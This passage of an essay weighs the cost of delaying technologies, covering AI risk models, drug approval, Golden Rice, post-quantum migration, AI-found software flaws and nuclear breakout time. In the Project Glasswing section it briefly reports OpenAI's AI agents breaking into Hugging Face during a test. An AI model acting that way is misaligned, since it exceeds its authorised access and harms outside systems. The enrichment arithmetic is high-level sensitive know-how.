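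The result is different again for step risks. In slides on the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) let the hazard vary with the speed of development raised to a power. If the power is 1, speed has no direct effect on total risk, which is the usual assumption about step risks. If the power is 2, going twice as fast doubles total risk, which could happen if several dangerous experiments interfere with each other. Better safety policy can offset some of that increase.

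Trammell and Aschenbrenner go further in a December 2025 version, concluding that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against treating a halt to all technological progress as the safe option. For AI, much depends on whether safety researchers mainly need more time or more advanced systems to study. A delay helps them if they mainly need time, but if they need better systems, it should come after those systems exist, as Bostrom proposes.

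### Measurements and guesses

The precise delays in these models come from inputs of very uneven quality.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average remaining life | About 40 years | Population statistics |
| Death rate of healthy young adults | About 0.07 percent a year | Population statistics |
| Value of a year of life in the United States | About six times yearly consumption | Economic estimates |
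| Extinction hazard from natural causes | Below 1 in 870,000 a year | Records of past catastrophes and the survival of other mammals |
| Extinction hazard from other human activities | 0.1 percent a year in the first example | Guess |
| Extinction risk from using AI | 1 or 2 percent a year in Jones's first model | Guess |
| Life expectancy after a successful launch | 1,400 years | Assumption about future medicine |
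| Risk if superintelligence were launched today | 20 percent in the first example | Guess |
| Rate at which safety work lowers that risk | 10 percent a year in the first example | Guess |

Jones calls his figures for the yearly risk of extinction from AI "completely made up". Surveys of experts are a slightly better source, but they measure opinion. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites one survey in which respondents put the chance that human-level AI causes an existential catastrophe at 18 percent on average, and another in which the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent. Respondents also had to consider when AI would arrive and how much safety work people would do first, so their answers are not estimates of p0, the risk of launching today.

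The rate at which safety work reduces the risk is even harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the risk before and after a year's work. Gan's pacing model also treats this rate as uncertain. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a guess of 50 percent for the risk in 2022, falling by one percentage point a year to roughly zero after 50 years. Those guesses favour waiting the full 50 years if the background hazard is 0.1 percent, but launching immediately if it is 2.5 percent, the hazard of ordinary mortality.

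## What is lost while people wait?

In Bostrom's person-affecting models, the main loss from waiting for superintelligence is the ordinary deaths that happen in the meantime, but nobody knows how many of those deaths superintelligence would prevent. The evidence on medicines and crops is better because researchers can sometimes compare a country that waited with one that did not.

Delay only postpones some benefits. A bridge that opens a year late will also wear out about a year later, so people get roughly the same use from it. But someone who dies of a disease while its cure is delayed never benefits from it. Other permanent losses are harder to see. If a better drug will replace a new one in 2040 whatever happens, a year's delay shortens the new drug's useful life by a year. And if delays make research less profitable, companies may never develop some drugs.

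The bridge's users lose little because the end date moves with the start date. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord asks whether the same is true of human history. He pictures quality of life as a curve that rises over time. His *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* defines the value of the future as the area under such a curve.

Suppose a year of human life is worth 100 units at today's quality and will be worth 300 in humanity's last year. If all progress stops for a year and then resumes, people live an extra year at today's quality. If an asteroid will end human history on a fixed date, the extra year replaces the final one, and humanity loses 300 − 100 = 200 units. But if the end will come from an invention that kills everyone soon after its discovery, the pause delays that invention by a year too, so humanity keeps its final year and gains an extra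 one worth 100.

Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely. With these figures, the delay is worthwhile on average only if the end date has more than a two-thirds chance of moving. If the last year were worth 1,000 units, that chance would have to be above 90 percent.

The argument is about delaying all progress equally, so it has little bearing on delaying a single technology. It also concerns everyone's combined welfare, and an extra year for humanity does not help a patient who died waiting for a cure.

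### Medicines that came late

Since 1938, American law has required companies to show that new drugs are safe. In 1962 Congress also required them to prove that the drugs work. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 requirement. About 40 a year had reached the market before 1962, and his method predicted a similar number afterwards, but the actual number fell to about 16. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

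But the number of new drugs had already begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not require similar proof until 1971. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. On that comparison, the stricter rules roughly halved American research productivity, and something else caused the rest of the fall.

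Physicians also noticed that drugs reached Americans later than Europeans, which the pharmacologist William Wardell called the "drug lag". But earlier access had its own risks. British patients could take the heart drug practolol, which American regulators never approved, from 1970. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it had damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens.

A 1992 law let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, which shortened reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2005) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. It put the loss from drugs that were submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons at 56,000 years of life at most. This leaves out any harm from drugs that stayed on the market.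 Still, much of the time saved was time that applications had spent waiting for a reviewer, when nobody was learning anything about the drug.

### Thalidomide

The best-known case for waiting is thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly asked for better evidence of safety, partly because of reports that the drug damaged nerves. The drug's German maker withdrew it in November 1961 after doctors linked it to severe birth defects, and the American company gave up its application the following March.

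Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies around the world. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors. West Germany, with about a quarter as many births a year, had several thousand.

Americans lost little by waiting for thalidomide, since they already had other sedatives. The delay also prevented birth defects permanently, because doctors in other countries linked the drug to injured children while Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, was holding up the application. If every country had waited without testing the drug in pregnancy, the same disaster would probably have happened later. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, with strict measures to keep it from pregnant women.

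Public anger over thalidomide helped pass the 1962 law, but Kelsey had already kept the drug off the market under the 1938 law. The case is therefore good evidence for testing safety before approval, but it is much less relevant to the 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness, whose costs Peltzman measured.

### How strict should approval be?

A regulator can approve a drug that does not work or reject one that does. American regulators conventionally allow a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing its trial, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what that limit should be to minimize the average harm to patients.

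An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), shows how the calculation works. It assumes that a drug is equally likely to work or to have only side effects. Approving a drug that doesn't work does each patient 0.07 of harm, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. Rejecting one that works does each patient harm equal to the severity of the disease, which the paper estimates from American figures on deaths and disability as 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

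Larger trials make both errors less likely, but they also delay good drugs. Montazerhodjat and Lo count the delay from each extra patient in each half of the trial as 0.004 percent of the harm from rejecting a good drug, so the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each half counts as 4 percent. They then find the combination of trial size and approval limit with the lowest expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
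|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9 percent | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6 percent | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1 percent | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3 percent | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2 percent | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives similar ranges, 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The usual limit is therefore much too strict for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lax for milder ones.

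These limits imply a rule for when a trial's results justify approving a drug. If q is the chance that the drug works, approval is worthwhile when q times the severity of the disease is greater than (1 − q) × 0.07. A drug for pancreatic cancer needs only about a 9 percent chance of working, while one for prostate cancer needs a chance of nearly 60 percent.

The figure for pancreatic cancer is probably too lenient. It counts the whole severity of the disease as the harm from rejecting an effective drug, as if the drug were a cure, but many cancer drugs add only a few months of life. The assumed even chance of success may also be too hopeful, because most candidate drugs for some diseases fail. And if companies knew that weak evidence was enough for approval, they might bring forward worse drugs. Still, the direction of the result is convincing, because a dying patient with no other treatment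 has less to lose from a bad drug and more to lose from a delay.

The method is Bayesian, meaning it combines a trial's results with what people believed beforehand. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that the FDA published guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices in 2010 but has only now done so for drugs.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. Scientists announced the first version of the rice in 2000, and supporters often cite Golden Rice as the clearest example of a delay that led to deaths.

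Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014), in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. They treated approval as an irreversible decision in which waiting has an option value, and calculated that waiting made sense only if the government believed the rice would impose costs of at least $199 million a year. They took this figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

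The loss of life is estimated from how much disease the rice would have prevented, which depends on how many people would have eaten it and how much vitamin A they would have got from it. In 2006 Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim estimated that each year the rice could save India about 200,000 healthy years of life on pessimistic assumptions and 1.4 million on optimistic ones. Wesseler and Zilberman's figure works out at 140,000 a year, so it isn't excessive if the rice was ready.

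The main dispute is whether Golden Rice was ready. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that opponents had not caused the delay, because breeders were still struggling to produce varieties that grew well enough for farmers. The first version also contained much less beta-carotene than one announced in 2005. If no usable variety could have reached farmers until halfway through the decade covered by the estimate, the approval delay can explain at most about half of the estimated loss.

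Opponents also question the benefits in general. SEARICE, a group that campaigns for farmers' control of seeds, says they are not worth the potential harm to the environment (HRonlinePH, 2024). In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), which is about another modified rice, MASIPAG, a Filipino network of farmers and scientists, blames malnutrition on poverty and falling real wages and wants governments to address those instead. But a child who lacks vitamin A now may die before wages rise, so this is an argument against vitamin A rice only if that rice displaces other help.

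The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial planting in July 2021. The Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, and the rice's developer, PhilRice, has asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. According to Daily Tribune's *DA no comment on CA's GMO verdict* (2024), the ban lasts until government agencies submit proof of safety and of compliance with the law. That condition is difficult to meet because the court had objected to a lack of "full scientific certainty", as Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports, and no amount of testing can provide that. In December 2025, the ban was still in force and the Supreme Court had not finished its review.

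The country still approves some modified rice. *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), by ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, reports that regulators approved a variety high in iron and zinc for planting in April 2026.

Even if the court lifts the ban, people will have to find Golden Rice in shops and choose to eat it. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a survey of 333 Filipino adults, in which willingness to eat the rice depended most on reliable information and on whether people expected to find it in markets. An estimate that assumes everyone would start eating it as soon as it was approved overstates the harm caused by delay.

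### Pausing all science for a year

With medicines and crops, the benefits and dangers come from the same product. Science as a whole also produces cures and dangers that are largely unrelated. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) examines whether the world would gain or lose from pausing science for a year. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them for long.

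Science brings higher incomes and better health, and Clancy estimates that the average dollar spent on it does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He weighs these benefits against the danger that science will let more people engineer deadly viruses. In his model, the yearly risk jumps once that becomes possible, and a pause postpones the jump.

Clancy takes the size of the risk from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were specialists and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The two groups still disagreed after months of debate. The table shows their median forecasts of the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years.

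| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 percent | 1.5 percent | 4 percent |
| Specialists | 1.22 percent | 8 percent | 10.25 percent |

Leaving extinction aside, Clancy finds that science is worth its dangers unless they kill more than about 0.15 percent of people a year. In today's population, that is about 12 million deaths every year, more than Covid-19 caused per year on average in 2020 and 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate. The specialists' forecasts imply a roughly 0.36 percent chance of such a pandemic each year between 2030 and 2050. For deaths to average 0.15 percent a year, each pandemic would have to kill about two fifths of humanity. On either group's forecasts, then, pausing science would do more harm than good.

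The possibility of extinction can reverse this result. The specialists' estimate of the yearly extinction risk is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, using the specialists' figures, faster science is a mistake for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, that threshold would be about 14,000 years if it rises in proportion as the risk falls. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but someone who expects humanity to last for millions of years might want slower science on either estimate.

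Whether a pause reduces exposure to the danger also depends on Ord's question about the end date. If something outside ordinary science, such as AI, will remove the danger on a fixed date, a pause means fewer years of exposure before then. But if science itself will provide the protection, a pause delays that protection too, and the dangerous period lasts just as long. Clancy considers this second possibility, in which faster science could even help, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

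### Estimating the loss from a particular delay

How many people die because a drug is delayed depends on much more than how many have the disease. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disease would kill 10,000 people a year if untreated and that a new drug would save 20 percent of those who take it. If only half the patients would get the drug in its first year, and an existing treatment already saves 5 percent of them, a year's delay causes 10,000 × 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 750 deaths. The figure would be 2,000 if every patient would get the drug and had no other treatment. The total is lower if the delay prevents deaths from side effects, and higher if it discourages companies from developing the next drug.

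Such estimates matter partly because the people a delay harms are hard to identify. Newspapers could photograph the children thalidomide injured, but nobody can name the patients who would have survived if regulators had approved a drug a year sooner. Regulators therefore have more reason to fear a bad approval than a long delay.

Delay also harms some people more than others. A healthy person loses very little when a cancer drug is late. Families who can afford vegetables, eggs and milk don't need Golden Rice, while those who live mostly on rice have the most to gain from it.

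Measuring the loss in money can hide this. In Jones's American figures, a year of life is worth a certain multiple of a year's consumption. If that multiple were the same everywhere, twenty years of life lost by people who consume $2,000 a year would count for no more than one year lost by an average American. Counting years of life avoids this problem but leaves out lost income.

A delay doesn't have to apply to everyone equally. The FDA lets some seriously ill patients with no good alternative take drugs it has not yet approved, while trials continue. This gives early access to the people who lose most by waiting, and keeps the drug from healthier patients until more is known about its risks.

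## How much warning do defenders need when a new kind of attack is coming?

Early access can also go to people who have to defend against a technology. Someone who discovers a new way to break into computers, for example, can tell the engineers who maintain them before telling anyone else. Defensive lead time is the time between defenders learning that an attack will become possible and attackers being able to use it. Defenders need enough of it to put their defence in place, which takes days for a web browser update but years for replacing the encryption in banks, satellites and power stations.

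Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening to the line, and it protects almost all web traffic. It relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time, but a large enough quantum computer could. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015), the cryptographer Michele Mosca warned that moving to safer methods would be "neither easy nor fast". The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* points out that programmers can patch an ordinary software bug once they find it, but so many systems are built on encryption that replacing it takes many years.

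### Mosca's inequality

Mosca's rule for judging how urgent the change is compares three lengths of time. X is the number of years that data must stay secret, Y is the number of years needed to change the systems, and Z is the number of years until the attack works. Attackers will be able to read some data too soon if

X + Y > Z.

Suppose a hospital's messages must stay secret for 10 years, changing its systems will take 7 years, and the attack will work in 12 years. Messages sent just before the change is finished must stay secret until year 17, so they will be exposed for five years, even though the hospital will have changed its systems well before the attack works.

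The exposure arises because attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. Changing the hospital's systems doesn't protect messages that attackers have already recorded.

| When the hospital sends the message | Must stay secret until | Readable too soon by |
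|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 10 | Not exposed |
| Year 2 | Year 12 | Not exposed |
| Year 4 | Year 14 | 2 years |
| Year 7, just before the change is complete | Year 17 | 5 years |

To protect every message, the hospital would have to finish by year 2, ten years before the attack works.

Delaying the attack by five years or changing the systems five years sooner would remove the exposure. But only a delay helps with messages that attackers have already recorded. If some records must stay secret for 25 years, any the hospital sent in the past 13 years will still be sensitive when the attack works, and new encryption can't protect the recorded copies.

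Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are usually less urgent to replace. An attacker who learns to forge them in 2035 can't use a forgery to log in to a computer in 2030. The exception is equipment with the signature check built into its hardware. The NSA warns that such checks may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime, so a machine bought today could still be vulnerable when attackers learn to forge signatures.

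### How far has the change got?

The inequality treats Z as known, but estimates of it vary and have been getting shorter. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common form of public-key encryption would take a quantum computer with 20 million qubits, its basic units. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to less than one million, still far more than any existing machine has. In a survey published that year by Mosca and Marco Piani, experts put the chance that a machine able to break this encryption will exist within ten years at between 28 and 49 percent. Google has urged organisations to be ready by 2029, and the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson told Semafor that such machines could plausibly exist by then.

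The replacement methods, called post-quantum cryptography, rely on different mathematical problems, which researchers believe even quantum computers can't solve. In June 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to adopt them in their most important systems by set deadlines (Infosecurity Magazine). The previous federal deadline was 2035 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain has kept its existing target (KBY Technologies, 2026, *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, has brought its own deadline forward by two years because AI is speeding up research on breaking codes (Cloudflare, 2026).

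| Who | What has to change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Cloudflare | All its systems | 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | How important systems agree on keys | End of 2030 |
| British organisations with sensitive data | Highest-priority work | 1 January 2031 |
| US federal agencies | Digital signatures in important systems | End of 2031 |

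An American agency that meets the 2030 deadline will protect secrets that must be kept for ten years only if the attack doesn't work before the end of 2040. If the attack works in 2029, the agency would have needed to finish by 2019, five years before the US government published its first post-quantum standards.

Web browsers have changed fastest, because a few companies make most of them and can update them remotely. By late October 2025, more than half of the traffic from people visiting sites on Cloudflare's network used post-quantum methods to agree on keys. But websites had barely begun to adopt post-quantum digital signatures. We can also infer little from web traffic about factories or hospitals with old equipment.

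### Ninety days to fix a software flaw

Defenders need much less lead time for ordinary software flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker confirms the problem, writes and tests a fix, and sends it to users. The researcher then publishes the details, so users know why to install the fix and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

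Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details even if no fix is ready. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team waits 30 days after the release so that users can install it. When attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

Without a deadline, a maker might leave users exposed for years, since fixing the flaw costs money and the public doesn't know about it. But if the deadline is very short, the researcher will publish the flaw before the maker can produce a working fix. In 2021 makers took 52 days on average to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported, so a 90-day deadline gives most of them more time than they need.

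A long wait also gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves. Suppose, using invented rates, that the chance of this is 1 percent a month. The risk over three months is then 3 percent. If many attackers start searching the same code with similar AI models, the chance might rise to 20 percent a month, which would make the three-month risk 49 percent. Better AI is therefore a reason to shorten deadlines, but only if it also helps makers produce fixes faster.

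Attackers now exploit flaws sooner after a fix is available, which leaves users less time to install it. The security company Mandiant found that attackers who exploited a flaw took an average of 63 days in 2018 and 2019, but only five in 2023. Verizon reported in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days to install half of the available fixes for serious flaws that attackers were known to use. The samples differ, and attackers never use most flaws, but a 50-day gap is too large to be an accident of measurement. VulnCheck, another security company, found that attackers had already used nearly a third of the newly exploited flaws it recorded in early 2025 by the day the flaws became public. Defenders could have had lead time on those flaws only if they were warned before disclosure.

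### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to give defenders that lead time. Anthropic said in a later post that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws without human help. The company withheld the model from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave access to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, several other large organisations, and about 40 more that maintain important software.

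The model found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. OpenBSD's developers fixed it, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws the model found in one new version of the Firefox browser. But when Anthropic announced the project, software makers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws the model had found by then.

The value of a head start depends on how much defenders can do with it. Suppose a model finds 6,000 flaws and programmers can fix 300 a month. In a six-month head start, they could fix 1,800, or 30 percent. Fixing the most dangerous flaws first would remove more than 30 percent of the danger. Hiring enough programmers to fix 600 a month would help as much as another six months. Users then have to install the fixes, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to get ready in *Preparing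 for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026).

The head start over other AI developers was short. Before the end of April, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that it did about as well as Mythos Preview on the institute's hacking tests. OpenAI had added safeguards against misuse, so attackers did not gain all the ability the tests measured. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that the time left to prepare was "not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. More than 100 companies gave a similar warning in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

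Nobody can say how many attacks Glasswing prevented, because there is no comparable set of software that the model didn't examine. The Firefox fixes suggest that Glasswing helped well-staffed projects. A small hospital, which had no access to the model, benefits only when its suppliers fix their products and someone at the hospital installs the updates.

Other developers have since staged their releases. In September, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model widely but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Limiting access does not remove the danger posed by the model itself. In July, OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to Insurance Journal's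 *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

### Should AI companies stop looking for weaknesses in encryption?

AI models have also become good at finding weaknesses in encryption, which take far longer to repair. In July 2026 Anthropic published two such results. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and the other improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, so publishing them gave attackers little help.

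VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause this cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the agency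 was also considering tighter restrictions.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued on 4 December for being careful about what researchers disclose but against slowing the research itself. She doubts that anyone can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few companies, so a pause would leave adversaries free to find the same weaknesses. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

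OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) cited Goldwasser in a joint statement the next day. They confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and said these were not an immediate threat to the public. The statement doesn't mention a pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time.

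Mosca's inequality helps in judging this argument. A pause may increase Z, the time until an attack works, if attackers would otherwise have stolen the results. A warning can reduce Y, the time defenders take to prepare. Cloudflare has moved its deadline two years earlier, which protects its future traffic about as well as delaying the attack by two years would. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their deadlines from several years away to the first half of 2027. So the research has already gained defenders some time.

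But the companies could have given that warning and then stopped. Once defenders know they must hurry, finding a better attack on the old encryption adds little to the warning and gives a thief more to steal. The case for continuing research on the replacement methods is much stronger, because defenders need to know whether those are sound before everything depends on them. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world is still choosing its new ones. Pausing only research on the old methods would keep most of that benefit, although techniques developed for one kind of problem may also work on another.

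The post-quantum replacements may not last. On 30 November Anthropic published results on the mathematical problems behind the two main post-quantum standards. According to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Still, Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) raises the more serious possibility that AI could break public-key encryption in general. People could still encrypt messages with keys exchanged beforehand, but strangers could no longer agree on a key over an open line, and no amount of lead time would restore that ability. The NSA advises buying equipment with enough spare processing power and memory to change encryption methods again.

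### Adaptation buffers

Defenders' head start with Mythos Preview is an example of what the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she describes it as the time between the first developer reaching a dangerous capability and that capability becoming widely available. She argues that as AI capabilities get cheaper, trying to stop them from spreading altogether would require increasingly intrusive controls, and that governments should instead expect them to spread and use the buffer to prepare. Using the buffer this way is a form of differential technological development.

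*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why defenders usually get some warning. Better chips and methods reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of capability, so more people can afford it each year. The largest developers use the same improvements to build stronger models, so they will tend to discover dangerous capabilities first. If a model costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will cost about $111 million in two years and $12 million in four, so a criminal group that can spend $12 million would be four years behind.

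The buffer is much shorter if a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, because anyone can then run it without paying for the training. Estimates differ on how far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated in 2026 that DeepSeek's V4, a leading open-weight model, was about eight months behind. Neither estimate is specific to hacking or codebreaking, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

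Eight months is enough time for most makers to fix a flaw and for careful users to install the fix, but it is less than a tenth of the seven years in the hospital example. Defenders get less than the full eight months if the developer takes months to notice what its model can do, or tells only a few of them.

Secrecy can lengthen the buffer, but a mathematical method for breaking a code is harder to keep secret than a model's weights. The weights are a very large file, and running the model takes expensive chips. The method might fit in a short document, and a rival may need only a hint that it exists to start looking for it. The public warnings of December 2026 gave such a hint, although they left out the methods. The warnings also led to a week of conflicting accounts that unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay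 (2026) report in *The world is not ending*.

A buffer is therefore useful when a defence exists, the people who need it adopt it in time, and nobody else obtains the attack before they have done so. Software updates usually meet the first condition, but people often install them too late. With encryption, the third condition is the hardest to meet because the attack has to stay secret for years.

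### Mirror bacteria

Defenders may have plenty of warning about some threats and still have no adequate defence. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from one form. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism made entirely from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little resistance. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect mirror bacteria. Some of the scientists had themselves hoped to create mirror life before they studied the risks. The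 group thought it was probably at least a decade away.

That would be a longer lead time than defenders have had for almost any software flaw. Researchers could use it to develop drugs against mirror bacteria, which might save some patients. But nobody could treat all the wild plants and animals in a forest or an ocean, and the bacteria might keep spreading there. The scientists concluded that countermeasures would probably not be enough, and recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed they would be safe.

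Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so these predictions rest on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria. Some researchers doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food to spread in nature. Studying immune reactions to individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, could settle part of the disagreement without creating the organism. If the warning is right, the years before anyone can build a mirror bacterium would be most useful for agreeing not to build one and learning to detect attempts.

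## What is gained by slowing a nuclear weapons programme that may not be stopped?

Efforts to limit nuclear weapons also aim mainly to detect attempts in time. A determined government can probably build a bomb eventually, so other governments try to slow the work enough to notice it and respond. They measure this by breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so.

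A state that has the fissile material still has to build a weapon and a means of delivering it. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) lists the steps for Iran. Engineers would have to turn uranium gas into metal, shape the metal into a core, assemble the other components and fit the weapon into a missile. Former American officials have said this could take about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 estimated that Iran could have the material in six months but would need about two years to build a bomb.

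Governments still concentrate on fissile material. Producing it is the hardest step in building a weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), and the later steps are easier to hide.

### How long would 5,060 centrifuges need?

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235. To enrich uranium, operators spin it as a gas in centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier uranium-238 outwards. One machine changes the mixture very little, so operators link many together.

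Separative work measures how much effort this takes. It depends on the quantities of product (P), waste (W) and starting material or feed (F), and on the fraction of uranium-235 in each (p, w and f). The formula is

P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x/(1 − x)).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. That is about 28 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, wrote in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that making that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, had been performing 0.75 to 1 unit a year.

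The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units. If each centrifuge produced one unit a year, this would take about 12 months. At 0.75 units each, it would take about 16 months.

The time falls steeply if the uranium is already partly enriched.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
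|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,900 kg | 5,000 units | 12 months |
| 3.5 percent enriched | 890 kg | 1,500 units | 3.5 months |
| 20 percent enriched | 146 kg | 290 units | 3 weeks |
| 60 percent enriched | 49 kg | 62 units | 4 to 5 days |

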